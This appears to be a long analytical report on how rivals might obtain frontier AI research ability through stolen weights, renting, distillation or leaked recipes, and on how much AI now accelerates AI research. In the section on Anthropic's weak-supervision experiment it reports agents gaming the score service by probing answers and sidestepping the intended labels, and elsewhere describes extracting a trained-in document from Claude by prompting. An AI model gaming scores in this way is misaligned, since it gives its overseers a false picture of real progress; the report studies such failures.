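A customer also has to reveal its work to a competitor, while a thief can keep its experiments private. A model can't improve an experiment without seeing the code, the results so far and the idea behind it, so the customer has to send all of these to the competitor's machines. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, even where it had earlier agreed to keep none, according to Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails*. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic has said it will use the data to deal with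 malicious activity and not to train models. That promise may be enough for a bank, but a Chinese laboratory would have to trust both an American competitor and the American government with its most promising ideas.

Access can also end without warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists a period when Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable to customers. A company that used a rented model for most of its research could lose that capacity over a weekend.

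### How outputs become training data

Distillation reduces this dependence, because the student model belongs to whoever trained it. The student's developer collects prompts, such as programming problems the student gets wrong, and sends them to a stronger teacher model. It then discards bad replies, for example by running the code against tests. The developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers from the prompts one token at a time, adjusting its weights to make each of the teacher's tokens more likely. It then tests the student on new problems and collects more data where it still does badly.

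Distillation takes skill. Lambert says researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse, and calls distillation a research problem in its own right.

The word originally had a narrower meaning, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it in 2015. Before it writes each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces this quantity at every position in the text:

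Loss with full probabilities = −Σ p(w) · log q(w), summed over every token w

A customer sees only the token that the teacher happened to choose, w*, so training on sampled text uses a simpler quantity:

Loss with sampled text = −log q(w*)

Averaged over many replies, training on the teacher's sampled text is equivalent to training on its probabilities, but it is much noisier with few replies. Suppose that halfway through a line of code the teacher gives one function name a 90 per cent chance and another 6 per cent. Anyone with the weights can read both numbers directly, but someone who sees only the text would need more than 500 replies to the same prompt, cut off at the same point, to estimate the 6 per cent to within about one percentage point.

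Lambert says that developers' interfaces don't expose the information needed for the 2015 method, so what people now call distillation is training on sampled text. A thief with the weights can use either method. If the thief's chips can't run many copies of a very large stolen model, the thief could use its full probabilities to train a smaller one.

Developers also hide reasoning traces. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives a one-line answer, and a student model trained only on the answer misses the steps, false starts and checks in the trace. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces soon after it had started. Anthropic treats attempts to extract even the summarised thinking of Fable 5 as distillation attacks.

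Much of what an automated researcher does is harder to hide. If it works on a customer's machine, the customer sees the code it writes, the commands it runs and the reports it produces. Lambert considers Claude's skill at this kind of multi-step work the main reason it had become a more useful teacher. But research is hard to turn into training data, because a project might take days of trial runs to yield a single example, and checking the conclusion might mean rerunning the experiments. Distilling a good programmer is therefore probably much cheaper than distilling a good researcher.

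### Why the student has to practise for itself

Training a model to imitate text is now only part of how developers teach it to reason. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely. Lambert points out that generating the attempts takes most of the computation and that the model being trained can't use another model's attempts in place of its own.

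This is because this kind of training corrects the student's own habits. If a student keeps misreading error messages, its failed attempts contain that mistake, and training can make it rarer. A teacher's flawless attempt doesn't contain the mistake and may depend on steps the student would almost never take, so scoring those steps gives the student little guidance on what to do next.

Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, argued in a June 2026 blog post that people overrate distillation because distilled examples mostly help the student model get started. A model that fails every attempt at a problem has no successes to reinforce, and a few good examples can get it past that stage. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without such examples, though that version was less efficient and somewhat odd. Beren concluded that cutting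 Chinese companies off from American models would not slow them much.

That conclusion is reassuring for Chinese developers, but it counts against distillation as a substitute for theft. If practice produces most of a model's ability, a distilled student still needs most of its training, and the chips to do it. Stolen weights already include the results of the practice the owner put the model through, however much computing power it took.

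Renting can help with other parts of the process. Beren thinks the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are things like the variety of practice problems, the ways a model can cheat on them and errors in scoring. A rented AI researcher could write problems and scoring programs. It could also grade the student model's attempts, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of having Claude do. The rival would save on expert labour, but would still have to generate the attempts on its own chips.

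### The models that customers can't use

Epoch AI also notes that distillation would be limited if leading companies reserved their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers. The same applies to renting. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the internal models are.

Before 2025, AI companies sometimes kept new models internal for months before releasing them. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Redwood says companies later began releasing models soon after finishing them, largely because of competition.

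In 2026 AI companies have often released models in stages. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a vetted list of organisations in April, and OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to roughly twenty partners in June, each approved by the American government, according to *Dario Altman*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of both companies. On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The public got it 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), so a rival would have lost little by waiting.

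Some models never go on sale. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic can therefore train its public models on the outputs of a better model, while competitors can train only on the outputs of the public ones.

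Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only about a month ahead on a general index of ability. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can stand in for its researchers, which is closer to what a thief would want, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't focus on general skills. If so, general indexes understate what a thief would gain. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8, higher than Mythos 5, so one result on this test shouldn't carry too much weight. Anthropic has also released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since then, and Model 2 may no longer be ahead of what customers can buy.

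More recent reports describe a wider gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently. Sources who want development to slow have a reason to stress how powerful the models are. But there is also public evidence for the gap, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

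Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It can test only models that outsiders can use, so this estimate leaves out any lead from unreleased models. If a developer's internal model is two months ahead of its public one, the open models are six months behind the developer.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Releasing a model takes safeguards, product design and legal work, all of which slow down a company that is trying to automate its research. Each release may also anger people who fear for their jobs. And a company might expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling what it has now. Even if the delay before release stayed constant, the gap would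 widen as research sped up.

Lambert, by contrast, doesn't expect any leading company to stop selling API access soon. Both views could be right, because a company can sell a very good model while keeping its best automated researcher for itself.

Patel wants a rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, makes a related argument that a large gap between internal and public deployment makes it harder for society to understand AI progress and react to it. Patel's rule would seem to give every customer access to the best automated AI researchers. But Patel also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse leading-edge AI research, so that America's adversaries couldn't use them for it. A rival could then rent the model for almost anything except the work it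 most wanted done, and couldn't collect examples of that work to train on. So even if companies released every model, a rival might still need to steal the weights.

### Four ways to get a rival's abilities

The table compares these methods with theft of the weights and theft of the recipe.

| | Capability obtained | Compute the rival needs | Can the owner cut it off? | Does it reach internal models? | Can the rival modify the result? |
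|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, as it was on the day of the theft | Enough to run the copies and their experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer access | The newest released model, except for tasks it refuses | Enough for experiments; the owner's chips run the model | Yes, at any time | No | Only as far as the owner's settings allow |
| Distillation | Part of a released model's ability, mostly in the areas sampled | Enough to train a model, including its practice, and then to run it | It can stop new samples but can't recall the student | No | Yes |
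| Stolen recipes | Whatever the rival can build with them | Enough for a full training run, and then to run the model | It can stop further leaks but can't take back the recipes | Yes, the methods behind them | Yes |

A rival with plenty of money, few chips and little to hide is best off renting the model for as long as the owner allows it. A government that plans years of secret research has more reason to want the weights, even if it could rent the same model today. A rival could also combine these methods. For example, it might rent a public model to help it adapt a stolen recipe, then use distilled examples to start training the new model.

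Developers can make renting and distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for unusual use, withholding reasoning traces and limiting what the model will do. Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, doubts that they can stop distillation without making their products less useful. Lambert thinks that stopping distillation may be almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would achieve much more.

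Guarding weights conflicts less with selling a product. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, including most of a company's own researchers, who can send requests to the model as customers do. Badly designed interfaces have let outsiders extract parts of a model, but Brundage thinks engineers can solve that problem. Brundage also expects distillation to fall short in some cases, so an attacker would still want the weights. An obvious example is an automated researcher that its developer won't sell.

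Brundage is much less hopeful about protecting recipes, which staff carry in their heads. If a developer kept its best automated researcher in-house and guarded the weights well, a foreign intelligence service would be left with stealing the recipe, and it would still need the chips to train a model.

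## How much of AI research models do now

The argument about stolen weights assumes a model that does most of its developer's research. Whether any model does so in December 2026 depends on whether you measure the share of code that AI writes, the share of research decisions that it makes, or the change in the speed of progress. These measures differ widely, though people tend to quote them interchangeably. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers, while people still make most of the decisions that matter. Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in autumn 2026.

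### Code, and the people who steer it

At Google, AI generated 25 per cent of new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent this year, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. In one complicated project to move code to a new system, developers working with AI agents finished six times faster than a year earlier.

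These percentages measure the share of code that AI wrote. If a researcher spends a week deciding what to test and an agent then writes the two thousand lines that test it, the share is 100 per cent even though the researcher made all the decisions. The percentages are also already close to 100, so they can't rise much further as AI takes on more of the research. A company could reach 100 per cent whether it still needed all of its researchers or none of them.

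Google DeepMind gave a more useful figure in its October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. AI was writing most of the production code by then, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents handled roughly one change in eight alone. This is only a rough guide to research, since many code changes are bug fixes, and steering could mean anything from correcting one line to designing the experiment.

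The company concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but that the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

### What DeepMind's chief said in November

On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu gave AI much more of the credit. Recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). AI systems help Google's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he promised that people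 would continue to oversee it. Agents already control some of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the October report covers only Argon. Companies can also release models more often without improving them faster. And a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed little. If each gain in capability takes more research effort than the last, progress would have slowed without extra help, which AI may have supplied.

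The two accounts do conflict over Argon. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to compute and investment, but in November its chief credited self-improvement for gains across a line of models that began with Argon. The October account deserves more weight on the size of the effect, because it rests on an index that the company tracked over time, while the chief gave no number in the interview. But the company had reason to play down AI speeding up its own development in a safety report, and to play it up in an interview after four product launches.

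### An experiment with a clear score

Anthropic's experiment with AI agents on weak supervision is much easier to assess, because Wen and colleagues published the set-up, the cost and the failures. In this problem, a small model labels training examples, making mistakes as it goes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The aim is to get the larger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

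Score = (accuracy reached − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

If the small model were right 60 per cent of the time and the large one could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, the agents' score of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent accuracy and the human score of 0.23 would mean 64.6 per cent.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working in its own isolated computing environment. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code and sent their predictions to a service that returned a score. They experimented on small models, with about half a billion and four billion weights, so a trial took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

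The human baseline was modest. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers rather than inventing new ones. At eight hours a day, that would be about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The result shows that agents can make substantial progress on a problem like this for $18,000 without being told how to proceed, but it doesn't show that one agent beats one researcher. The agents did worse when the researchers imposed a fixed workflow.

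People still shaped the work a good deal. They chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents drifted towards the same few ideas and made slower progress. A thief would face the same problem, because copies of one model tend to start with the same ideas. A hundred copies are therefore worth fewer than a hundred researchers unless a person or another program gives them different directions.

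The methods did not always work on new problems and models. Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on checking answers in mathematics and checking computer code. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the high-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of half a percentage point was within the noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, but they also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

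The agents also cheated. On the math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On the coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the small model's labels. They learned other correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how it affected the score. The researchers had predicted none of this, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very tight.

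The experiment implies little directly about research that has no score, because the agents learned what worked by submitting it. Even with a score, people had to decide what it should measure, catch the agents gaming it and find out whether the result held at full scale. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can pursue without overfitting. Capability research already has many scores, which would help someone who had stolen model weights, but the production trial is a reason to be cautious about small-scale ones.

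### Research without a score

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has since tried models on this kind of work. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it took the people. On the original version of the test, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months.

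METR's update to its time horizon plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

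Designing an evaluation is a fair proxy for making research decisions, because it requires deciding what is worth knowing and whether the test would reveal it. However, METR's own staff reached the verdict, and they know what they want from an evaluation in a way that a model may not. The companies' internal models may also do better than the public ones.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its data on whether AI progress has sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress had not accelerated on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models to compare. In July it also launched EBR-bench, which tests whether a model learns from its mistakes by having it play a complicated board game repeatedly. Researchers need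 this skill to avoid wasting computing power after failed experiments, but models struggled with the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence on speed also comes from METR, which had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

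The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Other estimates from this autumn are similar.

| Basis of the estimate | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
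| Benchmark index since October 2025, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is the main reason for caution. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Different ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

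The table's first two rows describe the same situation. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure plausibly exceeded it. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

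Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that its evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" anyway. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The redactions are still relevant to theft. If Anthropic thinks a few pages about its research process would speed up its rivals, it still considers know-how valuable even with agents doing much of the work.

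Many well-informed people were surprised by the result, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks nobody should have been. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the reason may be that progress among released models jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which are the ones a thief would want.

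### From twice the pace to a research multiplier

A benchmark index reflects growth in computing power as well as better techniques, so METR's figure is not a research multiplier. The older trends, in which techniques contributed a threefold gain each year and training compute a fivefold gain, allow a rough conversion. If the index tracks the combined fifteenfold gain, doubling its pace means a 225-fold gain each year. With compute still contributing fivefold, techniques must contribute 45-fold, which is about three and a half times their old pace on a logarithmic scale.

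AI is responsible for only part of that. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra progress and human researchers for the rest, people alone would now be improving techniques about fivefold a year. Raising that to 45-fold takes a research multiplier of about 2.3. The ends of METR's range give multipliers of 1.5 and 3.

This estimate depends on trends from before 2024 and on benchmarks that leave out the vaguer parts of research. It is close to the multiplier of 2 that Dean forecast for December 2026. In the summer, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research much less than their scenario had assumed, but they wrote that before METR published. Mowshowitz now puts progress several months ahead of the scenario.

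### Why more labour need not bring as much more progress

A multiplier of about two is small compared with the amount of work the agents do. Anthropic reported a large rise in its code output in the second quarter of 2026, and Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what it implied for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on work other than code, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work. Under these assumptions, researchers could produce only twice as much code even if writing it took no time. If they produce far more than that, either AI has shortened the other work as well, or people are writing code they would once have considered not worth writing. Kwa stresses that some of his METR colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

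Easier coding encourages people to try things they would once have skipped. One account in the discussion of Kwa's post describes a product development team that can now test more ideas, faster and for less money, but finds good ones about as often as before.

A hypothetical laboratory ranks a hundred ideas by their chance of working. The best has a 50 per cent chance, the second 25 per cent, the third about 17 per cent and so on, down to half a per cent for the hundredth. With its human staff it can test the top ten and should expect about 1.5 successes. With ten times the labour it can test all hundred and should expect about 2.6. Ten times the labour therefore brings less than twice the progress, even with enough chips for ten times as many trials. If the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers mostly wait for them, as the formula for combining labour and compute implies.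 Better judgement would help more than extra labour here, because the laboratory could then choose better which ten of the hundred to try.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In trials run by METR (2026), experienced programmers took longer to finish their work with early-2025 models than without AI, but thought they had been quicker. Later trials pointed to a speed-up, but the method had become less reliable by then, partly because many programmers would no longer do tasks without AI. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) therefore gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, which also had a small sample and coarse questions. Staff can feel five times as productive while their company's models improve at much the same rate as before.

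### What would show that AI does most of the research

After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had reached the "dramatic acceleration" described in its own safety policy. METR's official position is milder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that those models may plausibly have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

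Such thresholds measure speed, but the value of stolen weights also depends on how much the models need experts to direct them. Progress can double because models assist excellent researchers, and a thief gets the models without the researchers. A strong Chinese laboratory has its own experts, so it would gain a lot from today's models, while a government with chips but no experts would gain much less. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

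The companies expect this to change soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, and in May the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as Lermen reports. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and got earlier dates. He has Claude leading research there by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprinted in a newsletter, leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They have seen internal results that others haven't, but their companies also raise money on the promise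 of automation.

A developer could test directly whether AI does most of its research. It could give a group of agents a fixed share of its experiment compute for three months, with nobody choosing their problems or vetting their results, and give the same share to a team of its own researchers working with the same agents. It would then test both groups' techniques in full-sized training runs. If the unattended agents produced more than half as much improvement as the team, AI would be doing most of the research in the sense relevant to the argument. One good result would not be enough, because agents that run thousands of trials will sometimes get one by chance.

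The harder version of the test is more relevant to theft. The agents would have to work without the company's code, its records of past experiments or its usual chips, and still find techniques that work at full scale. No developer appears to have published results from either test.

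## How much know-how can be recovered from weights alone

Agents taking the harder test would start with a model and little else, as would a thief who took only the weights. The thief could examine the weights for signs of how the developer made the model, then ask the model to work out the rest. Researchers have tried examining open-weight models this way. It is harder to test whether a model can work out the rest, because it may already have read about the technique it is supposed to rediscover.

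### Architecture

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers, usually with labels. The number of tables shows how many layers the model has, and their dimensions show how wide each layer is and how many tokens are in the vocabulary. The dimensions don't reveal some details, such as the formula the model uses to track word order, but a thief can try the likely options and keep the one that makes the model best at predicting ordinary text.

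Banerjee is right that stolen weights reveal the architecture, but they don't show which other designs the developer tried or how much each feature of the chosen design helps. To measure how much each feature helps, a thief has to remove the features one at a time and retrain, which takes experiment compute.

### Training data

A model can't memorise all of its pre-training data. The pre-training text for OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, comes to 22.4 terabytes, more than 800 times the size of the 13-billion-weight version of the model at two bytes a weight. Post-training data is much smaller. OLMo 2 was trained to follow instructions on about 939,000 examples, and a model can memorise a good part of a set that size.

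Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered post-training examples by prompting the model with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation. Developers introduce these markers in post-training, so the model continues with text like the conversations in its post-training data. Many of the outputs were close copies of real training examples. The researchers had to compare meanings to find these copies, because matching exact wording would have missed at least nine tenths of them.

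They then trained the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. On seven of eight benchmarks, it beat the version trained on the original data or came within four percentage points of it. On the eighth, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 50 per cent and the other version scored 66. Data used in reinforcement learning can be extracted too. Barbero and colleagues trained a model this way on 57,000 maths problems, extracted a set of the same size from it and trained a fresh copy on that, with similar results.

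This method doesn't readily work for customers of a closed model, because the developer's servers insert the markers, but someone who steals the weights controls the markers and can try to recover post-training data this way. The method probably works less well for the exercises that make a model good at long research tasks. A maths problem and its answer fit in a paragraph, but a coding exercise may depend on a whole software project and a program that scores the result, and the model may never have seen the scoring program.

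Two other methods use the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for documents that would push the base model's weights towards the final ones, then tested those documents by training on them. When sorting news stories into four topics, a model trained on random documents got 65 per cent right, one trained on the selected documents got 80 per cent, and one trained on the real training data got 88 per cent. On a harder task with fourteen categories, the scores were 40, 60 and 88 per cent.

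Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, on known mixtures of different kinds of data, then tried to estimate each kind's share from the weights. For GPT-2, the estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. For BERT, the error was about 5 points.

These results are more modest than those of Barbero and colleagues, and both methods also require the base model, which a thief who copied only the finished model wouldn't have. Huang and colleagues further assumed access to the collection the developer drew its data from. All three teams worked with models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the trillion-weight model Dean had in mind, so the results show that weights can leak training data, but not how much a leading model would leak.

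### Training procedure and internal documents

The weights are the result of training and contain little about how the developer produced them. Morris and colleagues assumed that the person examining the model already knew the number of training steps and the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count "scaffolding and harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, among algorithmic insights, but the weights file doesn't contain that software.

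Weights do retain some traces of how a model was trained. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post, examined the table in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss that holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Many developers use a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. The row for a token that never appeared in training would only shrink, so its size gives some indication of the number of steps if the other settings are known. A commenter objected that too many factors affect a row's size for it to settle such questions without further experiments.

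The post's firmer finding was about data. OpenAI's GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary, which includes phrases from Chinese adult websites. GPT-5 could recognise some of them, so its training text probably contained them. This is more than OpenAI had disclosed. Its document on *gpt-oss* describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The finding is still far from a full training recipe.

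Developers may deliberately train a model on internal documents, which can make those documents recoverable. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user without access to the weights, got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a 14,000-token document about the character Anthropic wanted it to have. *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* (The Decoder) reports that he had several copies of the model reconstruct the text together. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that ten repeat attempts matched except for one missing parenthesis. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had trained the model on a real document and that most extracted versions were "pretty faithful" to it.

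The case shows that prompting can extract a document Banerjee's hypothetical thief wanted. But the conditions favoured extraction, because Anthropic meant Claude to absorb that text. A memo about training settings that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be much harder to recover. The risk of recovery rises if a developer trains its research agents intensively on its own code and experiment records.

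### What open-weight models have given away

If weights revealed how a model was trained, a company with enough chips could download the best open model and build its successor. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that this doesn't happen. According to the post, people worried in 2016 that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory, but today "they can use it but not improve upon it". The post puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones and says the gap has lasted for several years.

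People routinely fine-tune open models to make them better at particular tasks, so having the weights does help with improving a model. Weights alone appear to help less with building the next generation. The lag of open models behind the strongest closed ones is poor evidence about what weights reveal, because outsiders don't have the closed models' weights. Cases where a developer published the weights are more useful.

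In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model along with a report explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. By March, another group had released Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using public data. The published method was enough for the group to do this in about two months without using R1's weights.

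They reproduced R1's kind of training, though, not R1 itself. The version of Open-Reasoner-Zero that Barbero and colleagues tested has seven billion weights, about a hundredth as many as R1. DeepSeek's report left out the training data, and in June Morris and colleagues noted that there had been much public speculation about it, even though anyone could download both R1 and its base model. So the quick progress came from DeepSeek's report, and the training data, the main thing DeepSeek withheld, stayed hidden despite the open weights.

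This experiment tests only whether weights store techniques. Until recently, no open model was good enough at research to test whether weights can also be a source of new techniques.

### The system a stolen model needs

To do research, a model needs software to run it, tools for editing code and launching trial runs, and a way to tell whether an idea worked. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, measured how much this surrounding system matters. They gave AI agents the research questions and experimental set-up from three recent papers, but withheld the findings and turned off web access. In Station, a system where six agents choose their own directions and publish results to one another, the agents recovered 62.7 per cent of the findings. AI Scientist-v2, a rival system, recovered 14 to 21 per cent, depending on which of Station's three models it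 used.

The comparison is imperfect because Station ran the three models together, while AI Scientist-v2 ran them one at a time. But Du and Chung matched the time spent on experiments, and a narrower test supports the same conclusion. When they removed two features that keep Station's agents from abandoning difficult questions, recovery on one of the papers fell from 76 to 58 per cent, even though the models were the same.

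Station's code is public, so a thief could simply download it. Other parts of a research system are harder to come by.

| What the copies need | What a strong rival laboratory has | What a government with chips but no laboratory has |
|---|---|---|
| Software to run the model | Its own, plus open-source programs | Open-source programs |
| Tools for agents to write code, launch jobs and share findings | Its own, plus commercial and open-source ones | Commercial and open-source ones |
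| A codebase for large training runs | Its own, written for its own chips | Public code that somebody must adapt |
| Evaluation suites | Public benchmarks and private tests | Public benchmarks |
| Compute schedules: what to test, at what size, and when to scale up | Experience from earlier models | Very little |

The know-how in the last row is probably the hardest to replace, because a laboratory learns from its own failures which small results hold up in a full training run. A thief would also lack the developer's private software and tricks for running the model efficiently, which aren't in the weights, and so would run fewer copies on each chip.

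A strong laboratory nevertheless has most of the list, and a model can work well with tools built for another model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several models on six machine-learning tasks in *When AI Designs AI*. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average ranking when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the same program. The result shows that a Chinese thief who took a model as capable as Opus 4.8 would have gained little on tasks like these.

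### Whether a model can rediscover its own recipe

A blogger called bigsnarfdude asked two Claude agents to improve a small Qwen model's maths and told them that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had run out of memory. Almost at once, one agent proposed scoring several attempts at the same problem against each other, which removes the memory-intensive part of PPO. This is equivalent to GRPO, a method DeepSeek had published. The agents then found that the attempts in a group of four were often all correct or all wrong, so the model learned nothing from them, and switched to groups of eight. The model's score rose from 62 to 76 per cent.

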